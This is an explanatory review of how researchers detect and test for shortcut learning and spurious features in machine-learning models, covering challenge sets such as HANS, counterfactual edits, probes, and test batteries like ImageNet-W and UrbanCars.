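Reber and colleagues show how large such side effects can be. They studied reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score answers. In one experiment, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked the language model GPT-4o to rewrite each review, changing only whether it began with a vowel or a consonant, but GPT-4o also fixed the typos.

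One review contained typos, began with "It", and had a reward of −7.6. A rewritten version began with "Great" and had no typos, and its reward was −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with "It" again, the reward stayed at −5.6. The 2-point increase therefore came from fixing the typos, and starting with a vowel made no difference.

They correct for this by rewriting everything twice and comparing the two rewrites, leaving out the original. Both rewrites have been through the editor, so both have clean spelling. In the experiment, this estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong.

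The correction assumes that the side effects do not depend on the direction of the edit, and that their influence on the score simply adds to that of the feature. If GPT-4o fixed more typos when making a review favourable than when making it hostile, rewriting twice would not remove the error from the estimated effect of sentiment.

A generator used to edit images can learn the same correlation as the classifier under test, and may then alter signs of disease while removing a ruler. Weng and colleagues tried to limit this by confining each edit to a small region, but they report that some edits still changed more than intended.

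### Information that a model encodes but may not use

Researchers usually test whether a model encodes a feature by training a small predictor, called a probe, to recover the feature from the model's internal activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, gives two reasons why a successful probe does not show that the model relies on the feature. The probe may be detecting something that correlates with the feature, and later layers of the model may never use the information.

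A probe can recover little about a feature from parts of a representation that affect the model's answer, or read the feature from parts that don't. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the representation that corresponded to the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

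*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) examined what it implies when a medical model encodes a feature. The researchers trained models to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays. A linear probe could estimate patients' ages from a model's activations with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age every time and 6.4 years for a model trained to predict age. The effusion models therefore encoded some information about age, although they weren't trained to. Their error rates also varied with patients' age. These two facts together do not establish that the models used age as a shortcut.

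Age is a difficult case because it really does affect the risk of disease, so a model may be right to use it. Brown and colleagues count its influence as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without improving performance much. Their test has three steps:

1. Train many versions of the model with an extra output that predicts age. In some versions, training strengthens the information about age in the shared layers, and in others it weakens it.
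2. For each version, measure how well a probe recovers age, and how much the error rates vary with age.
3. Check whether the versions that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

They ran the test on the original X-rays, on a subset chosen to exaggerate the link between age and effusion, and on a subset chosen to remove it. They also ran it on a model that recognises skin conditions, including acne. In the table, a negative correlation means that versions with a smaller error in predicting age were less fair.

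| Training data | Difference in mean age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Effusion, biased subset | 11.2 years | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Effusion, balanced subset | Close to zero | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 (p = 0.07) |

How well age could be decoded from a model was, alone, a poor guide to whether the model relied on it. Among effusion models that encoded age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on biased data.

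Acne had the strongest association with age, the model encoded age well, and its performance was clearly unequal. Brown and colleagues nevertheless found no significant sign of a shortcut, and suggested other causes, such as the condition looking different in some patients. This conclusion is less certain than the effusion results, because the acne correlation is nearly as large as the one they accept as a shortcut in the original X-rays, and the p-value depends partly on how many versions of the model they trained. The contrast between the biased and balanced subsets is much more convincing evidence.

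### Models that could ignore part of the input

NLI researchers have drawn a similar inference from partial-input probes, which are models given only part of each example. If such a model can often answer correctly from the second sentence alone, one might naturally suspect that a model given both sentences ignores the first.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on the language model RoBERTa. It got 70% of SNLI examples right when given only the second sentence, and 91% when given both. They then took examples answered correctly by a model given only the second sentence, or by a simple model that counts words and short phrases, and rewrote the first sentence of each so that the correct label changed. For example, the second sentence in one pair describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. They changed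 the first sentence from her walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the second, to her riding it across the Sahara.

A model that ignored the first sentence would keep its old answer and be wrong. The model given both sentences got between 76% and 90% of the edited SNLI pairs right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when the label changed from "neutral" to "entailment" (the first sentence implies the second). These figures are rough because there were only 50 pairs for each change. They show that the model uses the first sentence at least some of the time, but it may still give too much weight to cues in the second, which could account for some of the remaining errors.

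In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea and found more mixed results. They replaced the first sentence with one from a random example, which should make the answer "neutral", and counted how often models changed an answer of "entailment" or "contradiction". Models trained on MNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time. Models trained on reading comprehension, where partial input was also highly predictive, changed their answers more than 95% of the time. Models therefore relied on strong cues in their training data to very different degrees.

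Accuracy on the usual test can stay the same despite this difference. Elazar and colleagues retrained one MNLI model with randomly matched pairs added to its training data. The share of answers it changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on the usual test stayed at 89.3%.

A high score on their test is evidence against only one kind of shortcut. As they point out, random sentences rarely have many words in common, so a model that relied entirely on word overlap could get a nearly perfect score.

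### Two cues with the same imbalance

An agent can also rely on a feature when it chooses an action. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained agents that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code is useful. In each run they added an irrelevant cue to either all the factual questions or all the mathematics problems. One search cue was a line that looked like a reference to a web index, and one code cue was a tag with the word "code".

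At test time, they gave the agent the same question with and without the cue and measured the difference between the two rates of tool use. This is the average effect from the formula above, with $f$ equal to 1 if the agent uses the tool and 0 if it doesn't. Inserting a line of text is a much cleaner edit than rewriting a review.

With the web-index cue, the agent searched on 40.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 0.9% without it. The code cues had little effect on factual questions, where the "code" tag raised the use of Python by 0.7 points on one set and 3.8 on another. Yet the training data was equally imbalanced in both cases, with the cue on every question of one kind and none of the other.

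Yang and colleagues think this happened because the agent learned one task and not the other. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed roughly flat. But when they attached code cues to the factual questions instead, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points, so it also seems to matter that the cue suggests the tool. The explanation is still tentative because the experiments used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a single training run per cue.

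Cues that caused more needless searching did not always reduce accuracy more. The web-index cue raised needless searching by 39 points, but accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, from 84.4% to 83.0%. The training reward depended only on the final answer, so the agent was not penalized for searching and ignoring the result. Another cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags, raised searches by only 9.5 points, but accuracy was 81.6% with it and 93.4% without it. Someone concerned about wasted searches who measured only accuracy would therefore have focused on the wrong cue.

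### What happens when the feature is removed

If a model depends on a spurious feature, the obvious remedy is to take the feature away. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that this can make predictions worse, even when the core features fully determine the answer. Their smallest example has two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and one spurious feature, $s$:

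$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in models of this kind.

Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and predicts $2z_1$. With $s$, it can split the work, giving $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, because $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2$. Its prediction is then

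$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

If $\alpha$ is 2, the model with the spurious feature $s$ is exactly right, and removing $s$ introduces an error of $2z_2$. If $\alpha$ is −2, the model with $s$ has an error of $4z_2$, and removing $s$ halves it. The training example is the same in both cases, so we can't tell which one applies from the relation between $s$ and $y$ in the training data.

Khani and Liang prove a more general version for linear models with fewer training examples than features. Even if we know every value of $s$ and $y$ in both the training and test data, we can't tell whether removing $s$ will raise or lower the error, because that also depends on the core features. The only exception is when $y$ is a fixed multiple of $s$, in which case removal never helps. Balancing the data so that $s$ and $y$ are independent doesn't guarantee that removal will help either.

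The researchers found a similar pattern in a small neural network trained on 1,000 photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell whether a person was wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature was a separate label for earrings, which they then withheld.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earring label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
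| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the label lowered overall accuracy by one point and raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on which of the two matters more. The earrings were still visible in the photographs, so the network may have continued to rely on them without the label. Khani and Liang also found that the gap between the two kinds of model shrinks with more training data, at least on a set of handwritten digits, so models trained on many examples may lose less accuracy.

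Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. In a linear example with two spurious features, removing one raised the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. For the celebrity photographs, Khani and Liang gave one network labels for both hair colour and earrings, and another only the earring label. Accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick was 37.0% with the hair-colour label and 33.3% without it.

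## Challenge sets

A challenge set is a test set built so that a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. Like editing an input, it tests whether a model relies on a feature, but it uses a fixed collection of questions that anyone can give to any model.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, built a very small challenge set. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from 2024, on 200 examples of an unnamed function of two numbers, such as f(13, 17) = 15. Both "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" fitted every example. On the test questions, the two rules gave different answers, such as 19 and 3 for f(17, 5). The scores for the two rules were 65.3% and 34.7%, which add up to 100%, so the model apparently always followed one or the other.

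The designer of a challenge set predicts which questions a model will get wrong, and what it will answer instead, if it relies on a particular rule. Wrong answers therefore identify the rule that produced them, unlike those on an ordinary hard test, which can have many causes.

A challenge set starts from a hypothesis about a shortcut and can be written without using any model, whereas an adversarial attack searches for inputs that fool a particular model for any reason. The distinction is loose in practice. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) groups HANS, the NLI test that exposes reliance on word overlap, with a dataset whose creators used human feedback to find examples that fool models. It separates both from ordinary NLI datasets that come from other sources. A model may fail on a new source because the vocabulary is unfamiliar or because the annotators used the labels differently.

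Sometimes the exceptions are so rare that testers have to construct them. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) asked models whether a logical formula can be made true. When a random formula has few constraints, the answer is nearly always yes, so a model that always answers "satisfiable" looks competent. On unsatisfiable formulas with few constraints, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku failed almost completely as the formulas grew. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 and o3-mini did better, but their accuracy also fell on larger formulas.

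### Answers that should stay and answers that should change

An invariance test changes an irrelevant part of the input and checks that the model's answer stays the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that reads patients' records from several hospitals and gives weight to formatting markers. Reformatting a record should not change the diagnosis, so an invariance test could reformat records and compare the diagnoses before and after.

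In one such test, Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses. Half of the training cases included an early suggestion that was right 70% of the time. On the same clinical evidence, the model's test accuracy was 65.8% without a misleading suggestion and 37.0% with one.

A sensitivity test changes the input in a way that should change the answer, and checks that the model's answer changes. For example, Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the first sentence of NLI pairs so that the correct label changed.

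Testers need both invariance tests and sensitivity tests because either kind is easy to pass alone. A model that gives the same answer to everything passes every invariance test, and one that changes its answer after every edit does well on many sensitivity tests.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever the second sentence repeats material from the first. In the training set, they found 2,158 examples where all the words of the second sentence occur in the first and "entailment" is correct, and only 261 where it is wrong. About half of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, so a model could classify them correctly by learning another shortcut based on negation.

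They built HANS in four steps:

1. They defined three heuristics, each a special case of the one before.
2. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one.
3. They chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in any combination, and used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in every relevant construction.
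4. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all.

The table gives an exception to each heuristic, with the original results for BERT, then one of the best language models.

| BERT answers "entailment" if the second sentence... | First sentence | Second sentence | Accuracy where the heuristic is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
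| is an unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI. HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", so a model that couldn't process the sentences correctly and guessed at random would score about 50%. BERT's scores of 4% and 16% on the non-entailment examples are much stronger evidence that it learned a wrong rule than scores near 50% would be. Its average over all six combinations of heuristic and label is 55%, which would have looked like guessing.

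HANS was also hard for crowd workers, who got 76% of a sample right, compared with 92% for MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists got 97% on HANS. The crowd workers were about equally accurate where the answer was "entailment" (75%) and where it was not (77%), so they probably weren't using the heuristics.

BERT did not always follow the heuristics. It got about half of the pairs right when the first sentence begins with a clause such as "Unless the senators ran" and the second asserts that they ran. But it got none right when the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

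### Later models on HANS

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two newer models on 1,000 MNLI examples. Other researchers prompted models without further training. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, gave GPT-4o only an instruction, and Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, put eight worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Preparation | HANS overall | HANS where the heuristics fail |
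|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2019 result) | Trained on MNLI | 55% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned on 1,000 MNLI examples | 69.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tuned on 1,000 MNLI examples | 72.2% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Eight examples in the prompt | 73.1% | Not reported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Eight examples in the prompt | 86.9% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | Instruction only | 82% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | Eight examples in the prompt | 88.1% | Not reported |

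The two tuned models got at least 92% on MNLI and at least 99% on the half of HANS where the heuristics work. They scored below chance on the other half, so models much larger than BERT still relied on the shortcut. None of the models in the table is a current frontier model. HANS has also been public since 2019, so it may have been in the training data of any of the newer models.

The prompt strongly affects the score. When Honda and Oka prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash to consider the reasons for every label before choosing one, its score rose from 73.1% to 85.4%. Failure with a single prompt therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

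A better score can also come from a new bias. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning alongside the text. Its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. They found that the graphs exaggerated small differences between the sentences, which made GPT-4o reject entailment more often. Rejecting entailment more often helps on the exceptions in HANS but causes errors elsewhere.

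A score is even harder to interpret when the model has been trained on the test's own material. *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of good and shortcut-based reasoning, some of them built from HANS, and the model then scored 99.6% on HANS. This shows that a model of that size can learn the distinctions HANS tests, but it gives little evidence about shortcuts outside HANS.

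In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), two kinds of test gave conflicting results. The paper corrected BERT-base for a series of shortcuts and measured how often the model changed its answer after edits that should not have affected it. After the corrections, BERT changed its answer less often, and its ordinary accuracy was unaffected. But the first correction lowered the HANS score from 59.0% to 56.6%, and the score reached 62.3% only after later corrections. A second NLI model checked that each edit preserved the label, but if that model shares a shortcut with BERT, it may have missed edits that changed the label.

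### Grids, minimal edits and rewritten problems

HANS covers one family of shortcuts in great detail. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed CheckList, a more general procedure based on how programmers test software. The tester draws a grid with abilities as rows and types of test as columns, then fills in the cells, often with templates. Here are two rows of an invented grid for a model that rates restaurant reviews.

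| Ability | Simple case | Answer should stay | Answer should move in a known direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The soup was not good" is unfavourable | Replace "was not" with "wasn't" | Add "I would not go back"; the rating should not rise |
| Names | "Maria loved the soup" is favourable | Replace "Maria" with "Fatima" | Add "Maria hated the dessert"; the rating should not rise |

Ribeiro and colleagues found many failures this way in commercial sentiment systems that did well on standard tests. The grid helps testers think of abilities they would otherwise have skipped, but someone still has to choose which abilities to list in its rows.

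Contrast sets, introduced by Gardner et al. in 2020, start from real test examples instead of templates. Experts, ideally those who built the dataset, make small edits to an example, usually changing the correct answer. For instance, they might change "a slow film that rewards patience" to "a slow film that punishes patience". The original and its edited versions form one set, and the model counts as consistent on that set only if it answers all of them correctly.

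Consistency is a much stricter measure than accuracy. Suppose each set contains one favourable review and one unfavourable edit of it. A model that ignores the edited words gets exactly one of the two right, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%. If a model has accuracy $a$ and its errors are independent, it gets all $k$ members of a set right with probability $a^k$. At 90% accuracy and four members, that is about 66%. Low consistency can therefore reflect ordinary mistakes as well as a shortcut, so testers should compare it with $a^k$ before attributing it to a shortcut. In the original study, models did considerably worse on the contrast sets than on the test sets they came from.

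GSM-Symbolic (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, applies the idea to arithmetic. It turns questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, into templates and generates new versions from them. An invented example is "Ana picks 12 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many does she pick?" Changing Ana to Omar should leave the answer at 36, while changing 12 to 17 should make it 51. A variant adds an irrelevant remark, such as "three of the apples were green", which should not affect the answer. Models of that time tended to score lower when the numbers changed, and much lower when an irrelevant remark was added. The drop with new numbers is the weaker evidence of memorisation, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder.

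Testers can also delete information needed to solve a problem. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) removed the general rules from 60 logic problems to see whether models had been answering from background knowledge. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 58.3% to 43.3% when it answered directly, and from 68.3% to 45.0% when it reasoned step by step. A model that ignored the rules would have kept its score. The sample is small, though, and the first drop amounts to nine problems.

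### A gap in the data or a weakness in the model

A model may fail a challenge set because its training data gave it no reason to learn the right rule, or because it cannot learn that rule. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, suggest training the model a little further on a few challenge examples and then testing it on both the challenge set and the original test set. There are three main outcomes:

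- The challenge score rises to match the original score, which stays high. The training data probably had a gap.
- The challenge score barely moves. The model itself probably has a weakness.
- The original score falls. The two sets probably differ in some other way, such as how often each label occurs.

In a larger experiment of this kind, McCoy and colleagues retrained their models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI. BERT's score on the exceptions rose to 100% for all three heuristics, and its MNLI score barely changed, so the fault was mostly in the data. An older model, which ignores word order and so cannot distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor", reached only 26% on the word-overlap exceptions after retraining, and its MNLI score fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

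To check whether BERT had memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues withheld some from training and tested it on those. BERT got 100% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects without having trained on any. But when they withheld passive sentences where "entailment" is correct, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors", its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 0%. The training data still contained passives labelled "non-entailment", so BERT had probably learned to give every passive that label.

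They also tried an outside dataset of comparisons between two things, such as which of two animals is nastier. The extra training raised BERT's accuracy on the exceptions from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. So a perfect score after fine-tuning shows that a model can learn the tested patterns. Testers can only find out whether it has learned the general rule by using patterns it has not trained on.

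### Scores that change between training runs

A model's initial weights and the order of its training examples usually depend on a random seed. Runs with different seeds tend to get nearly the same score on an ordinary test set, but Zhou and colleagues showed in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) that scores can differ enormously on challenge sets. In three recent runs by Ravuru and Srivastava, BERT's accuracy on the word-overlap exceptions averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

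We should expect this if the training data barely constrain the answers. MNLI contains so few exceptions that a training run can produce a model that handles them in almost any way and still fits the data.

Zhou and colleagues also point to the similarity of the test items. If a model gets one sentence from a template right, it tends to get the others right too. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance between runs in whether a model gets a single item right, and $\rho$ the average correlation between items. The variance of accuracy on $n$ items is then

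$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

With 1,000 items and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the standard deviation is 1.6 points if there is no correlation and 35 points if the correlation is 0.5. In the second case, generating more sentences from the same template will hardly reduce the standard deviation, and new templates would help more.

Differences between training runs can be mistaken for progress. Min and colleagues got an average of 52% on HANS from ten runs of BERT-base, while *Peel, Don't Whack* reports an average of 59% from three. Since BERT is right on nearly all the entailment pairs, these averages imply roughly 7% and 20% on the non-entailment pairs. Researchers usually address this by training several times and reporting the spread. A method meant to remove a shortcut should beat the baseline by much more than that spread.

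Prompted models avoid this source of variation, but their scores depend on which examples the prompt contains. Across four random selections of examples, Honda and Oka's HANS scores had standard deviations between about 1.4 and 3.6 points, small enough that the best models in their study could still be distinguished from the worst.

### Shortcuts in generated tests

Templates let a designer control exactly what each item contains and generate new items that no model can have memorised, but they may also introduce new regularities. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found many such regularities in CLADDER, a program released in 2023 that writes yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which variables influence which, gives some probabilities, and asks, for example, whether an action would make an outcome more likely.

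For one type of question, the program doesn't use the probabilities. The answer to "does X affect Y" is always no, and the answer to the negated version is always yes. For another type, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" nearly always gives the right answer. This second pattern is less of a problem, because comparing the two probabilities is the correct method when nothing else influences both variables.

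To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Its only inputs were surface features, such as the length of the question, certain phrases and a few of the numbers. It got 87% right, compared with 94.7% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning.

They then removed the background statement and the description of what influences what, without which most of the questions have no definite answer. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points across five frontier models. Even when they removed the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut GPT-5.2's accuracy over repeated runs from 100% to about 0%.

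Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely seen CLADDER questions in training and learned their patterns. There is good evidence that models can learn this way, since four open models started at 52% to 64% and all exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 examples. The evidence that frontier models did so is weaker, because a model that can guess an answer without the causal description may still use the description when it is there, just as NLI models that can answer from one sentence often use both.

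The transfer results are also ambiguous. On CounterBench, an independent set of similar questions, every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%. The random forest trained on CLADDER got 79.1%, and the fine-tuned open models got 59% to 72%. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns, they should have done better than chance. Strangely, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5.6 Sol performed equally badly, though they are years apart. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may partly explain the low scores.

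Clarke and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is to build a generator whose output contains only patterns found in the real world, which they think is unlikely to be feasible. The second is to keep the generator and all its output private. If neither is practical, they recommend training a simple model on the public data and reporting its score beside those of the language models.

That last remedy takes little effort and is most informative when applied to each type of question separately. On questions whose answers depend only on the wording, the random forest got 100%, while GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got 69.7%, so it evidently had not learned the easiest shortcut in the data. On questions about what would have happened under different circumstances, with no chance involved, the random forest got 48.6% and GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.0%, a score that the surface features tested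 by Clarke and colleagues cannot explain.

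## Wide test batteries and the case for them

A test battery is a collection of tests aimed at different shortcuts, with the results reported together. The argument for using one has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Data usually contain several shortcuts.
2. A single test detects only the shortcuts it targets.
3. Fixing one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another.
4. A claim that a model is robust to spurious features therefore needs many tests.

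The conclusion follows from the first two premises alone. The third implies that anyone who repairs a model should then rerun every test, including those the model passed before. Narrower claims require less testing. For example, a hospital that only wants to know whether its model relies on rulers needs one good test for rulers.

### Several shortcuts in the same data

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that ImageNet classifiers rely on watermarks, in addition to the backgrounds and textures that researchers already knew about. Many training images labelled "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, usually naming a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton images in the validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing, has one. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, got 48% of those validation images right,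 compared with 76% across all 1,000 classes.

To measure reliance on the watermark, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a transparent watermark over every image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across all the models they tested. Accuracy on cartons, however, rose by 40 points for ResNet-50 and 26.7 on average. Hiding part of a carton should not make it easier to recognise, so the watermark seems to do more than cover the object. Versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions from the web, also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. At least one of the web collections used to train them contains watermarked cartons too.

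The first premise is therefore true of ImageNet. It is also true of NLI data, where negation words, word overlap and sentence length all help predict the answer.

### What one test misses

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, assembled a battery called Shortcut Suite, which tests language models for six shortcuts in NLI. Three are the heuristics from HANS. For the other three, they altered 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs in ways meant to preserve the correct answer:

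- Negation: add a true statement with a negation word, such as "and green is not red", to the second sentence.
- Position: add a phrase such as "and red is red" five times, in different places for different pairs.
- Style: rewrite the first sentence in the style of the Bible.

The table shows the accuracy of two models that received only an instruction. The HANS rows cover the pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

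| Test | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 85.6% | 76.2% |
| HANS: same words | 100.0% | 97.7% |
| HANS: unbroken run of words | 73.5% | 48.6% |
| HANS: complete grammatical unit | 80.0% | 47.2% |
| Negation | 54.3% | 53.1% |
| Position | 67.4% | 56.2% |
| Style | 70.0% | 62.5% |

A tester who tested only for the first HANS heuristic would have found almost nothing wrong with either model. Yet Gemini-Pro got fewer than half the pairs right for the other two heuristics, which are special cases of the first.

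Having several tests also helps to interpret each one. GPT-4 lost 31 points on the negation test, but some of that loss may come from the oddness of the added phrases rather than from reliance on negation words. It also lost 18 points on the position test, where the added phrases are just as pointless but contain no negation.

Yuan and colleagues tried four prompting strategies, with and without three worked examples, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. Given worked examples alone, Llama 2 70B got 3.6% of the exceptions to the first HANS heuristic right, compared with 66.2% when it also reasoned step by step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts when they answer directly. Their results for three sizes of Llama 2 support this when the prompt has worked examples, but without examples, the middle-sized model was by far the worst on two of the three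 heuristics.

Besides accuracy, the suite measures the model's stated confidence, how close the output is in meaning to the prompt, whether the reasoning contradicts itself, and the average of those last two scores. Stated confidence was usually well above accuracy. A separate NLI model detects the contradictions, so that metric may be affected by the same shortcuts that the suite tests for. All the language models in the study are now several generations old, and the suite is mainly of interest as an early example of the format.

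Testing on data from a new source can't replace all these tests, because some shortcuts work there too, although it should expose those created by the way people collected one dataset. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found such persistent shortcuts in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Like several published studies, they trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays using positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

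The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. One cause was the markers that label the body's left and right sides, which differed in style between the two original sources. Pasting in a marker typical of the positive images raised the models' estimated odds of COVID-19. Markers in the Spanish images did not follow the same pattern, so testing on those images exposed the shortcut.

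The patient's position in the frame, by contrast, distinguished positive from negative images in both datasets, so a model that used it would also have done better on the Spanish images. The models did use it. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the collarbones to the top edge of an image, their estimated odds of COVID-19 rose. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and either might correlate with the disease.

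DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the models' performance. This assumes that shortcuts caused all of the performance loss on the Spanish images. They checked some other explanations, such as overly complex models and different definitions of a positive case, and none accounted for the loss. Testing on new data can reveal only the shortcuts that don't work on that data, and testers rarely know in advance which ones those are.

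### Repairs that shift reliance to another cue

In Khani and Liang's linear example, removing one spurious feature raised the weight on another, so the third premise can be true. To find out whether the same thing happens in image classifiers, Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset. Each image has a car in the centre, a background, and another object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Backgrounds include alleys and forest roads, and the other objects include fire hydrants and cows.

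In the training set, the background matches the type of car in 95% of images, and the other object also matches it in 95%. The two cues are independent given the type of car, so both match in $0.95^2$ = 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%. In the test set, all eight combinations of car, background and object are equally common.

The table compares ordinary training with a method by Sagawa and colleagues that gives more weight to whichever group a model does worst on. The method needs labels for the spurious features, which Li and colleagues supplied for the background, the object or both. Ordinary accuracy weights the groups in the same proportions as the training set, and the other columns show how far accuracy falls below that figure when a cue doesn't match.

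| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Fall with wrong background | Fall with wrong object | Fall with both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| With background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| With object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| With both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for one cue more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by the other. This is likely because the uncorrected cue still matches the car in 95% of training images, so relying on it is the easiest remaining way to reduce errors.

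Accuracy on the images with both cues wrong rose from 28.4% under ordinary training to 39.5% with background labels and 40.8% with object labels. Someone who looked only at those images would have concluded that both repairs worked, so Li and colleagues report the falls separately.

They found the same pattern in methods that try to infer the shortcut from a partly trained network. After one pass through the training data, the network's answers matched the background on 82.6% of images and the object on 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. When Just Train Twice, one of these methods, used the network from the first pass, it reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object. When it used the network from the second pass, it had the opposite effects.

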